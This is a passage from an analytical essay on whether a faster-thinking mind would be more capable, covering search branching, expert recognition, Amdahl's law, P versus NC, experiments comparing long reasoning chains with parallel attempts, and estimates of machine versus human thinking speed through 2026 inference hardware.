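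Better guesses also help more directly, by reducing the options at each step. Cutting them from ten to five makes a six-step search 64 times shorter and a twenty-step search about a million times shorter. On any problem of three steps or more, a thinker at ordinary speed with five options per step will finish before one who is five times as fast (k = 5) but has ten.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the faster mind can solve every problem that needs up to k times as much thought, because a problem with a only slightly longer solution may need five times as much thought. Extra speed would therefore add little to what the mind can solve if most difficult problems have long solutions and few clues along the way.

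Many problems are easier than that. If each step has only one option (b = 1), as in a long calculation, there is nothing to search, and a mind that is five times faster (k = 5) gets five times as far. The same is true when a thinker can tell whether each step is right before taking the next. A combination lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, nobody needs more than 60 tries. In the time this takes, the faster mind could open a clicking lock with 30 dials, but if the lock were silent, the extra speed wouldn't be enough for even one more dial. Real research falls somewhere between these two cases, and how much a speed-up helps depends on how often a thinker can check a step before taking the next.

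### Experts mostly recognise the answer

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews evidence that experts seldom search through many options. Novices typically deliberate carefully over every option, and often still do badly because they don't know what is relevant. In the psychologist Gary Klein's model, expert decisions begin with recognition. A firefighter who recognizes a typical garage fire also has a sense of what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what to do. Experts run a mental simulation only when the situation is unfamiliar, for example by picturing where to attach a rescue harness and whether it would put dangerous force on the person.

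Sotala expects AI systems to work in a similar way, because they can't calculate every possibility either and must learn which few features of a situation matter. Deutsch likewise says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining attention more narrowly to promising moves. Narrowing attention in this way, as experts do, makes b smaller in the formula.

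Thinking faster does little for recognition, which already takes an expert almost no time. It does more for the simulations that experts run in unfamiliar cases. It could also help a mind become an expert by fitting more practice into each year, but practice works only with feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions by James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of case each time and never find out. A fast mind could check its own practice in mathematics by thinking, and so might improve its guesses several times faster than a person, but in weather forecasting it would still have to wait for the next day's weather.

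Some things may be too unpredictable for anyone to learn. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up as a prediction reaches further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps. Making a model more certain takes exponentially more computation, so this is the same as the search-depth argument, with time in place of steps. Sotala agrees that there are limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His evidence is a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran on questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The best amateurs, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away, even though they had no special expertise in most of the subjects. A central part of their method was to break a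 question into what would have to happen for the answer to be yes or no.

The result supports Sotala's view that performance above the ordinary human level is possible. It is weaker evidence that speed is valuable, since much of the result apparently came from better ways of thinking about the questions.

Narrow attention may also exclude the right answer. Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 who wanted to know how the world could generate plenty of electricity a century later. Part of the answer lay in the properties of the uranium atom, which hardly anyone had explored. A machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, however fast it was. The risk grows with the number of steps in a problem. A thinker who keeps the right option 99% of the time at each step will still lose it in about three-quarters of 145-step problems. Extra speed can help, because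 it leaves time to go back and try some of the options that looked unpromising.

### When a better method looks like extra speed

From the outside, it is often difficult to tell better guesses from speed. The travelling salesman problem with 20 cities has about 60 million billion possible round trips. A computer that checked a million of them per second would need about 1,900 years, and one five times faster (k = 5) would need about 390. A better method, known since 1962, works out the best way to visit each group of cities, then reuses that answer instead of working it out again. It takes about 420 million steps, or seven minutes on the original computer.

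The two computers are the same and only their methods differ. Yet someone who saw only the finished route might conclude that the second computer was about 145 million times faster, and someone who had waited years without an answer from the first might conclude that the second had an entirely different kind of intelligence. A pure speed-up divides the time for every task by the same k, whereas a better method helps enormously with some tasks and not at all with others. With five cities, for example, the clever method is slower, because it needs about 800 steps when there are only 12 round trips to check.

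Speed can also be mistaken for greater ability, because a fast mind can use its speed to make fewer mistakes. Suppose two people each get a certain kind of calculation wrong 20% of the time, and one of them is five times faster. The faster one can do each calculation five times and take the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent and the answer is a simple yes or no, the error rate falls to about 6%, and the faster person will seem more careful or more talented, not just quicker. Repeating the calculation helps with random slips but not with a misunderstanding of the question, which would produce the same wrong answer all five times.

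## Whether more hardware or more thinkers can stand in for one fast thinker

Five people at ordinary speed could do those five calculations in parallel and take the same majority vote, so for that job they are as good as one person who is five times as fast (k = 5). If every job were like this, a large enough team of slow minds could always match a fast one, which is roughly what the hardware view implies. The best example supporting that view is the human brain, which produces quick results from very slow parts.

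### A brain made of slow parts

A neuron takes a few milliseconds to collect its inputs and fire, millions of times longer than a processor takes to perform one operation. Yet people can recognise a face or understand a word within about half a second. *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, points out that this leaves time for at most 100 steps in a row if each neural step takes five milliseconds. A conventional program that ran only 100 instructions could do little more than add up a short list of numbers, so the brain must use its roughly 86 billion neurons to do an enormous amount of work at every step.

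The limit applies only to quick mental acts. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for 7,200 half-second acts in a row, each of which can use the result of the one before. Deliberate thought is therefore a long series of acts, each of them massively parallel. The proof requires such a series, whereas an expert who recognises the right move needs only one or two acts.

Language models have a similar structure. Nearly all are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers and then produce one token, a word or part of a word. Each layer does many calculations at once, but the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in a row before it produces the next token. To reason through more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

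### Two uses of one argument

The claim that enough hardware can reproduce the brain's parallel power appears in two arguments. One is a reply to people who may accept that a computer is faster at each step but expect the brain to stay ahead because it does billions of things at once. Engineers can build parallel machines too, and a fast processor can simulate many slow ones by updating each in turn. If updating a model neuron took a single operation, a processor that does a billion operations per second could update five million neurons 200 times a second. About 17,000 such processors could update a whole brain's neurons at that rate.

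Real neurons would need far more than one operation, since each has thousands of connections. Sotala cites estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second for emulating a brain in real time, and much lower ones for an AI that doesn't copy the brain. Whatever the right number is, a machine with enough hardware and the right software could match the brain's parallel processing and still take each step faster. This reply seems sound, but it shows only that a fast digital mind is possible, not how much its speed would be worth.

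The other argument is against the threshold view. If total processing is all that counts, a mind with k = 5 is equivalent to five ordinary minds. Universities and companies already combine thousands of minds, so humanity would have crossed any such threshold long ago. People could match a faster mind by hiring more staff or running more processors, and the difference would be only of degree.

This second argument, against a threshold, assumes that many slow parts can do what one fast machine does. That is a stronger premise than its converse, which the reply about human advantage requires.

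### Taking turns works in only one direction

A fast worker can replace several slow ones by doing their jobs in turn. If five researchers each read a paper a day, a researcher who works five times as fast (k = 5) can read all five papers in the same day. This works even if the five talk to each other, because the fast one can work as the first researcher for a minute, make a note for the second, and then switch roles. One mind at k = 5 can therefore do anything that five ordinary minds can do in the same time, provided it knows everything they know, has enough memory to keep their notes apart, and doesn't need to be in five places at once.

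Several slower thinkers can stand in for one fast thinker only if the work can be divided among them. In a long calculation where each line depends on the one before, five people can't work out the fifth line until someone has finished the fourth.

Most jobs are a mixture. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave a rule for how much extra processors help, now known as Amdahl's law. If n workers can share a fraction f of the work evenly, and one of them has to do the rest alone, the job gets faster by a factor of

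1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

An astronomer might spend one month designing a search for comets and then 19 months inspecting photographs. Only the inspection can be divided among more people, so f, the fraction of the work that can be divided, is 0.95. With a thousand people, the inspection would take about 14 hours and the whole job just over a month, about 20 times faster than one astronomer working alone. A million people would barely improve on that, because the design would still take a month.

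The same formula gives the number of ordinary workers needed to match one fast worker:

n = f / (1/k − (1 − f))

This has a solution only when the serial share of the work, 1 − f, is smaller than 1/k.

| Serial share of the work | Workers to match k = 5 | Workers to match k = 20 | Workers to match k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 21 | 111 |
| 1% | 6 | 25 | impossible |
| 5% | 7 | impossible | impossible |
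| 15% | 17 | impossible | impossible |
| 20% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

A mind with k = 5 is fairly easy to replace. Seventeen people can match it even when 15% of the work is serial. Matching a mind with k = 10,000 would require less than 0.01% of the work to be serial, which is about one working day in a 40-year career. The hardware view is therefore much stronger for modest speed-ups than for the huge ones that Bostrom and Vinge discuss.

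The table also overstates the team's performance, since it leaves out the time people spend keeping each other informed. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of a thousand has almost half a million.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson answered Amdahl by pointing out that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem, which supports the hardware view. In Sotala's summary, the part of the problem that can be split up grows as people add data, while the serial part stays the same. The astronomer's team could inspect a thousand times as many photographs in the original 20 months. One person would need about 19,000 months to do that, so the team does 950 times as much work. An astronomer with k = 5 would do only five times as much. If the aim is to find a rare comet, the team is far more likely to succeed.

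Amdahl and Gustafson are both right, because Amdahl asks how soon a fixed job can finish and Gustafson asks how big a job fits into a fixed time. More photographs don't help when the design of each search depends on the results of the last. If a discovery takes 30 searches in a row, the team of a thousand needs about 31 months, most of it spent on design. An astronomer with k = 5 would need ten years, so the team would still finish far sooner. But an astronomer with k = 100 would need only six months, and the team couldn't match that however many people it added.

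Extra hardware could also go into a single mind. Sotala suggests that more parallel power might work like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more in each decision. Brain size does seem to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, but this is weak support, since whales have larger brains than people. If Sotala is right, a mind with more working memory might understand a problem whose parts make sense only together, which neither a group of minds with less working memory nor a faster one with less could do. That would be an advantage in quality, and a reason not to treat all processing as interchangeable.

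### Work that nobody knows how to split

The serial share in Amdahl's law depends on the method used, and someone may find a less serial method for the same problem. Adding a million numbers by keeping a running total is serial, because each addition needs the previous result. But half a million workers could each add one pair, a quarter of a million could then add those results in pairs, and so on. They would have the total after 20 rounds.

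Xu and Sato (2026) describe this difference in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* by treating a computation as a network of small steps, with an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. The network's size is the number of steps, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. A single worker needs time in proportion to the size, and no number of workers can finish in less time than the longest path takes. For a million numbers, keeping a running total gives a depth of about a million, while adding in pairs gives a depth of 20.

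Xu and Sato apply this to two kinds of reasoning model. A model that writes out its reasoning can work through the network one step per token, so the number of tokens grows with the network's size. A model that feeds its internal state back into itself can, if it is large enough, handle a whole layer of the network in each pass, so the number of passes grows only with the network's depth.

Some problems might have no shallow network. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, has a precise version of this question. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve together much faster, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, if the number of processors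 can grow as a fixed power of that size. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. The P versus NC question is whether every problem in P is also in NC, and most researchers expect the answer to be no.

A problem can look serial for decades before someone finds a way to split it. One example is pairing each of n people with one of n jobs, given a list of who can do what. Researchers have known since the 1980s how to do this quickly in parallel if the processors can make random choices. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a June 2026 paper that removed the need for randomness, which put the problem in NC, the class of problems that can be solved quickly in parallel without it.

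Other problems seem much harder to speed up by adding hardware or thinkers. Suppose guests are queueing for a party, and the host admits each one unless that guest has quarrelled with somebody already inside. The host can find out whether the last guest gets in by working down the list, but each decision may depend on all the earlier ones, and nobody knows how to find the answer in a few rounds for every pattern of quarrels. This problem is P-complete, which means that an NC method for it would yield an NC method for every problem in P.

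P versus NC was apparently still open in early December 2026, even after AI systems had solved many old problems in the field. The theorist Lance Fortnow describes the closest results in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. If a calculation uses only additions and multiplications, is of reasonable size, and produces a polynomial of reasonable degree, it can always be done with a depth no greater than about the square of a logarithm. For these calculations, extra hardware can take the place of most serial work.

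No such guarantee exists for circuits built from ordinary logic gates, but nobody seems to have proved that these circuits are more limited, either. For example, Fortnow says it would be a major advance to prove that circuits this shallow can't count the solutions to hard search problems. A proof that P and NC differ would immediately imply that result, at least for the usual version of NC that allows a different circuit for each input size.

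Experts disagree about how long such questions will stay open. After a week in which AI systems proved several lower bounds (results showing that no method can be faster than a certain limit), Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Eight days later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he sees no good approach to the problem and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Settling P versus NP would not by itself settle P versus NC, though a method strong enough for one might well help with the other.

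Cryptographers rely on the belief that some calculations can't be split among many computers. In 1999 Ron Rivest published a puzzle that takes about 80 trillion squarings, each of which starts from the previous result, and he expected the solution to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running a single processor core for about three and a half years. A rival team, using hardware designed for fast squaring, needed about two months. As far as anyone knows, a million more ordinary computers would hardly have helped. Someone who knew the two secret prime numbers behind the puzzle, however, could have solved it in moments.

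We would learn little about a mind with k = 5 even if we knew whether P equals NC. NC allows more processors than anyone could build. If the number grows as the cube of the input's size, an input of a million items needs a billion billion processors. And if P and NC differ, P-complete problems can't all be solved in a few rounds, but a team might still solve them five or five hundred times faster than one person. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it ignores constant factors such as a speed-up of five.

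### One long chain against many short ones

Language models allow a more direct test, because the same model can use its test-time compute on one long chain of thought or on many separate attempts. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues compare the two on a task where the model is given a shuffled list of links between numbered points. The links form two separate networks of the same shape. The model has to decide which of two end points is in the same network as a given starting point, so a random guess is right half the time.

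In the simplest version, each network is a single path. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that if a method looks up the neighbours of one point at a time on a path of length L, L − 1 lookups are always enough to get the answer, but a method with (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer is right exactly half the time. On a path of length 100, 49 lookups are no better than none. They also tested large reasoning models and found that majority votes didn't help until each chain of reasoning reached a minimum length.

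A harder version has junctions, where one branch is short, one is long and one is a dead end. The researchers trained small transformers on these networks, one to write out only the shortest route and another to write out a whole search, including its wrong turns. With five choices in a row, the model that wrote out its search found a valid route every time, while the shortest-route model never did. The shortest-route model couldn't compute far enough ahead to choose the right branch, so it guessed, and it had not learned to turn back.

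A guesser picks the shortest route through d choices with probability 1 / (3 × 4^(d − 1)), and the success rates of the shortest-route models followed this formula. For d = 5 that is one chance in 768, so it would take about 1,770 short chains for a 90% chance of at least one success. For d = 10 it would take about 1.8 million. The length of a full search grows only roughly in proportion to d, so one long chain can replace exponentially many short ones.

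A third model had learned to write down one route, not necessarily the shortest. When the researchers retrained it on its own successful answers, its success rate with three choices rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. Its chains also became longer, and it began to back out of dead ends, though none of its original training examples did so.

Three larger models, each with 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. They needed about a thousand tokens before they did better than chance, and extra attempts helped only after that. *Let Me Think!* is less clear about the best use of tokens beyond this point. In its experiments with small models, a longer chain worked better at every total budget, but its discussion concludes that extra attempts eventually become the better use of tokens, because lengthening the chain brings diminishing returns.

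These experiments are strong evidence against isolated attempts but weaker evidence against parallel work in general, because the short chains never exchanged results. Processors that exchange results could work out, for each point on a path, which point lies two links ahead, then four, then eight, and cover more than a thousand links in ten rounds. Finding connections in a network is a problem in NC. A research team is more like processors that exchange results than like a thousand people who work in separate rooms and then vote.

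### Voting on a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested voting on a task that needs almost no insight, because the model only has to repeat the same steps correctly and never has to decide what to do next. The model gets a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total.

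The researchers had Gemma3 12B, a mid-sized Google model, either write out its reasoning or answer directly many times, with the final answer chosen by vote. Both methods used about the same number of tokens. Voting did slightly better than a single direct answer but much worse than written reasoning. It also did worse than a single direct answer from a larger model.

Voting should work very well here if mistakes are independent. Suppose a model gets 99% of its steps right and one mistake ruins the total. It has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. With three independent attempts and a vote at every step, accuracy per step would rise to 99.97%, and the 69 steps would become about 2,300. Gemma's small improvement suggests that its attempts tended to fail on the same steps. When each turn contained two words instead of one, models that answered directly failed almost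 at once, which left few right answers to vote for.

Sinha and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They note that numbers can in theory be added in parallel, so the result may reflect what these models have learned to do without writing anything down. They also say that voting is much more competitive in mathematics.

### Problems on which separate attempts win

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in mathematics. *Does Thinking More always Help?* tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school and competition problems. The researchers made a model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" when it would have stopped. The smallest model normally used 385 tokens on a grade-school problem and got 82.2% right. It got 87.3% right at 1,100 tokens, but only 70.3% at nearly 16,000. When the researchers instead used 16,000 tokens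 for separate attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose about ten points above the normal level.

That is a fair comparison of two ways to use tokens, but a weak test of serial thought. The problems need only a few hundred tokens, and a model that has already finished gains little from being told to continue. The models were also small, and the researchers didn't train them to use the extra length.

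*ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) attributes the disappointing results of long chains partly to "Tunnel Vision", a model's difficulty in recovering from early mistakes. Wen and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from the openings of failed solutions to competition problems. The longer the flawed opening, the less often the model reached the right answer, even with plenty of tokens left. They then trained models to write several lines of reasoning in parallel and merge them into one answer. With eight lines, accuracy across four mathematics tests rose by an average of 12.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

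The extra lines of reasoning took only 7.1% more time. A chip that runs a language model spends much of its time fetching the model from memory, and several lines can share each fetch. In a separate timing test, 16 lines took less than twice as long as one. For today's AI systems, adding parallel lines of thought often takes little extra time, but speeding up a single line is hard.

Evidence that separate attempts work better does not show that many slow minds are better than one fast mind, because the fast mind can make the same attempts one after another. A person who tried this would remember the earlier attempts and might repeat their mistakes, but a digital mind could restart from a saved copy each time. The fast mind can therefore use either strategy, while the slow minds are limited to working in parallel.

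### Recognising the right answer

Extra attempts help most when someone can tell which one succeeded. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) measured this by comparing eight attempts by small models with one attempt by a larger model from the same family. It used programming problems, where a computer can run each candidate program on test cases and discard those that fail.

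| Programming test | 3B model, eight attempts | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The 7B model matched or beat the larger one on all four tests and was 1.3 to 5.9 times faster. The 3B model fell behind on two of them. This experiment compares numbers with quality rather than with speed, since the larger model is better at each attempt. The larger model also got only one try. Even so, the experiment shows that several weaker minds can replace a stronger one on some work.

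Galanti and colleagues also had the model write its own test cases. On BigCodeBench, the main difficulty was that these tests often failed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, the model produced no correct program for many of the problems, even in many attempts.

If one attempt in ten succeeds and someone can recognise success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one right answer. If one in a million succeeds, it takes 2.3 million attempts for the same chance. If nobody can recognise success, more attempts may only produce more wrong answers to choose from.

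The experiments suggest that separate attempts work best when a problem is short enough for one attempt to succeed fairly often, the attempts fail in different ways, and a vote or a test can pick out a good one. Many school mathematics and programming problems are like this. One long chain works best when each step needs the previous result and a short attempt must stop before it reaches any useful evidence, as in the network task. A long research project probably contains both kinds of work. Different people can try different proofs of the same lemma at once, but nobody can build on the lemma until one of them succeeds.

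### What a varied group knows

So far we have assumed that the slow minds differ from the fast one only in speed. Human groups are more useful than groups of copies because their members know different things. Suppose a problem requires a method that one researcher in ten knows. There is a 65% chance that at least one of ten researchers with unrelated training knows it, but only a 10% chance that ten copies of one researcher do.

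A fast mind can acquire some of this variety by studying, but it has to know which field it is missing. In early 1953 James Watson was trying to fit together the four chemical bases of DNA, using shapes he had found in textbooks. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared an office with him and Francis Crick, told him that some of those shapes were wrong. With the corrected shapes, Watson soon found how the bases pair up. If he had thought five times faster, he would have finished trying the wrong arrangements sooner, and more reading might not have helped, since the mistake was in the textbooks.

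## How much faster than people machines think

The speed-up factors in the examples so far, from 1.1 to a million, are all assumptions. Estimates of the real factor for machines over people range from about 1 to more than a million, largely because writers measure different things.

### Neurons and transistors

The biggest numbers come from comparing the parts that brains and computers consist of. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom does this. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor goes through about 2 billion clock cycles, the ticks at which its circuits take their next step. The processor is therefore faster by a factor of

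2,000,000,000 / 200 = 10,000,000

Signals also travel faster in a computer. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres per second at most, and optical links can carry them at up to the speed of light, 2.5 million times faster. If any two parts of a system had to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain could be at most 60 centimetres across, while a computer could be the size of a dwarf planet.

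Bostrom uses these numbers to explain why the brain has to do so much in parallel, not to show that a computer would think ten million times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do turn the comparison into an estimate of thinking speed, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the danger of superintelligent AI. They start from a billion switchings a second for a transistor and 100 spikes, or firings, a second for a fast neuron. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations for each spike:

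1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, assumes that hundreds of transistors store the state of one neuron and must change 1,000 times in sequence for every spike. This allowance covers only sequential operations, because transistors that work in parallel make the machine more expensive but not slower.

Simulating a spike may take far more than 1,000 operations, because a neuron has thousands of connections, but many of those operations can run at the same time. In a simplified model, a neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and fires if the total is high enough. With 7,000 connections, separate circuits can do all the multiplications at once, and adding the results in pairs takes 13 rounds. At about eight clock cycles for each multiplication or round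 of addition, that comes to 112 cycles in a row. Real neurons are more complicated, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed figure for how much computation it takes to simulate whether one fires, but they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand steps in a row.

### A clock cycle is not a thought

Clock speed says little about how fast existing AI systems think, as the AI researcher Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). No useful computation finishes in one cycle. On the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, even access to the nearest store of memory takes about 30 cycles. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine large tables of numbers. The quickest takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model might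 have 100 layers, each with two such multiplications in a row:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That allows 50 sequential tokens a second, each taking about 28 million clock cycles. Better output also tends to take longer. Commenters on Erdil's post mention that a model with fewer layers would produce each token sooner but give worse answers, and that GPT-3.5 was faster than the more capable GPT-4.

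Erdil prefers to compare throughput, measured in arithmetic operations per second. He estimates the brain's at about 10^15, roughly the same as that of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. The chip draws 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20. Based on these figures, he sees "no meaningful sense" in which the models of early 2024 thought faster than people. He would accept that AI cognition had become faster in an important sense if all the world's AI systems together did far more operations per second than all human brains.

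However, throughput doesn't measure how quickly one system will finish a long chain of reasoning, which is what the speed-up factor describes. The figure for the brain is also very uncertain, since the estimates Sotala cites for emulating a brain start a thousand times higher.

Yudkowsky and Soares present their figure as what is physically possible, not as a forecast. Read that way, it is compatible with Erdil's account of 2024 chips. In the discussion of Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips similarly argues that a machine with a separate multiplier for each of the 175 billion connections in a model the size of GPT-3.5 could run one to two million times faster than a brain, though it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100.

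Another participant replies that distance would slow such a machine down. With a million billion multipliers, it would be more than a kilometre across, and light takes over three microseconds to cover a kilometre. If every part had to share one clock, that clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second, or 300 times faster than the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer proposes using thousands of chips with separate clocks, though signals would still take time to pass between them. The engineer concedes that nobody is likely to build the machine, because slower systems that share hardware earn more money from the same silicon.

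Other defenders of the hardware comparison argue from power density, the power used per unit of volume. A processor draws about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. A brain draws 20 watts in about 1,300 cubic centimetres, or 0.015 watts per cubic centimetre. The chip's power density is about 65,000 times higher, and engineers often use extra power to run the clock faster. So a chip that could run the brain's computation at all could probably run it thousands of times faster than the brain does.

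This argument doesn't depend on what counts as one operation of a neuron, but it assumes that a chip does as much thinking per unit of energy as a brain. On Erdil's figures, the H100 needs 35 times as much energy, which cuts the factor of 65,000 to under 2,000. Memory, wiring and cooling also take up most of a computer's volume.

Clock speed matters when the circuit stays the same. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* describes a new computer that apparently contains the same chip as its predecessor, running at 2.8 billion cycles a second instead of 1.4 billion. Its computing power and memory bandwidth doubled. But a brain and an AI chip have very different circuits, so even if a brain has a clock speed, the ratio of the two clock speeds isn't the ratio of their thinking speeds.

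### Why tokens take time

Engineers can measure a language model's speed directly, and the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, rather than clock speed or arithmetic. Suppose a model has 50 billion weights, the numbers it learned in training, and each takes up one byte. To produce a token, the chip must fetch all 50 gigabytes from memory. At 3 terabytes a second, roughly the rate of an H100, this takes about 17 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes only a tenth of a millisecond.

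The chip can therefore give one user at most about 60 tokens a second. It can use each fetch to work on answers for 100 users, which raises total throughput to 6,000 tokens a second, but each user still gets 60. Companies that run these models have to choose between speed for each user and total throughput. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Nvidia's GB300 system has 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens a second, and 100 times when each gets 120. The older H100s evidently lose a much larger share of their throughput when each user gets faster answers.

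If several chips share a model, each has less to fetch, but they have to combine their results after every layer. Cerebras (2026), which makes a rival kind of chip, points out that this communication eventually outweighs the gain, so adding hardware makes the model slower. Its own chips are whole silicon wafers, each with 44 gigabytes of memory beside 900,000 processor cores. A wafer can move 21 petabytes a second, about 7,000 times as much as the chip in the example. A large model still needs several wafers, but each one holds complete layers and only passes its results to the next.

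### One model at two speeds

In August 2026 OpenAI began offering selected customers GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on these wafers. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the service runs the model up to 14 times faster than normal and produces up to 750 tokens a second. This implies about 54 tokens a second for the standard service, very close to Erdil's estimate from two and a half years earlier.

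Ultrafast mode is the closest real example so far of the comparison between a researcher and a machine that differ only in speed. According to Cerebras, GPT-5.6 Sol has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings with or without Ultrafast mode. If only the fast version solves a problem in time, the difference is therefore due to speed alone.

Speed used to require a weaker model. As Fortune (2024) reported, in February 2024, one month after Erdil's post, the chip company Groq showed a chatbot that produced 500 tokens a second, and Cerebras announced more than 2,000 that September. Both companies' systems ran models much weaker than the best available at the time. Even in early 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, OpenAI's coding model passed 1,000 tokens a second only because it was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex.

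Large models then caught up within a few months. VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that Cerebras was running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at 981 tokens a second, and that no service using GPUs, the usual AI chips, came close. Three weeks later, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) announced more than 1,000 tokens a second for another trillion-parameter model on ordinary GPUs. The service was about ten times as fast as the normal one and cost customers three times as much.

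In October OpenAI extended Ultrafast mode from Cerebras hardware to Nvidia GPUs, offering it there for the newer GPT-6 Astra at up to eight times the standard speed (Harris 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). OpenAI widened access in November (Keverenge 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and by early December its *Fast mode FAQ* listed Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

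These speeds will probably keep rising for a while. In *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), Cerebras sets a target of 5,000 tokens a second for the largest models in 2027, more than 90 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists further options, such as terser reasoning, a vocabulary of longer tokens, and chips with one model's weights built into the circuits. All of these together could cut a programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, though the essay offers this figure as a guess. Some of the options also simplify the model, which might change its abilities.

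### Tokens, words and thoughts

A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so 750 tokens a second is about 560 words a second. Fast typists type perhaps one word a second, while people speak about two and a half and silently read about four. How much faster the machine is depends heavily on which of these activities is used to measure human thought.

| Human activity | Words per second | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast |
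|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1 | 40 times faster | 560 times faster |
| Speaking | 2.5 | 16 times faster | 225 times faster |
| Silent reading | 4 | 10 times faster | 140 times faster |

A model that generates 50 tokens a second is already several times faster than human reading speed, though Erdil describes the two as not too far apart. Even by the more cautious conversion in the discussion of Erdil's post, where 50 tokens are only about 20 words, the model writes 20 times faster than a quick typist. The gap is far larger in multiplying numbers, which computers do at least ten billion times faster than people, according to the same discussion.

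None of the ratios in the table measures how much faster a machine thinks. An author who types a word a second could type a 90,000-word novel in 25 hours but may need a year or more to write it. Most of the year goes into deciding what to write, and much of that thinking never turns into words. A chess player can likewise see a good move without describing it. A model also does a great deal of hidden calculation inside its layers before it produces each token.

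Models also differ in how many tokens they need. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol used about 10–30% more output tokens than the model it replaced, though it also scored higher. But according to APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 70% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for equivalent tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol used 30,000 tokens on a task, Astra would use about 9,000. GPT-5.6 Sol would then need to generate 750 tokens a second to finish in 40 seconds, while Astra would need only 225. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims that newer models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens.

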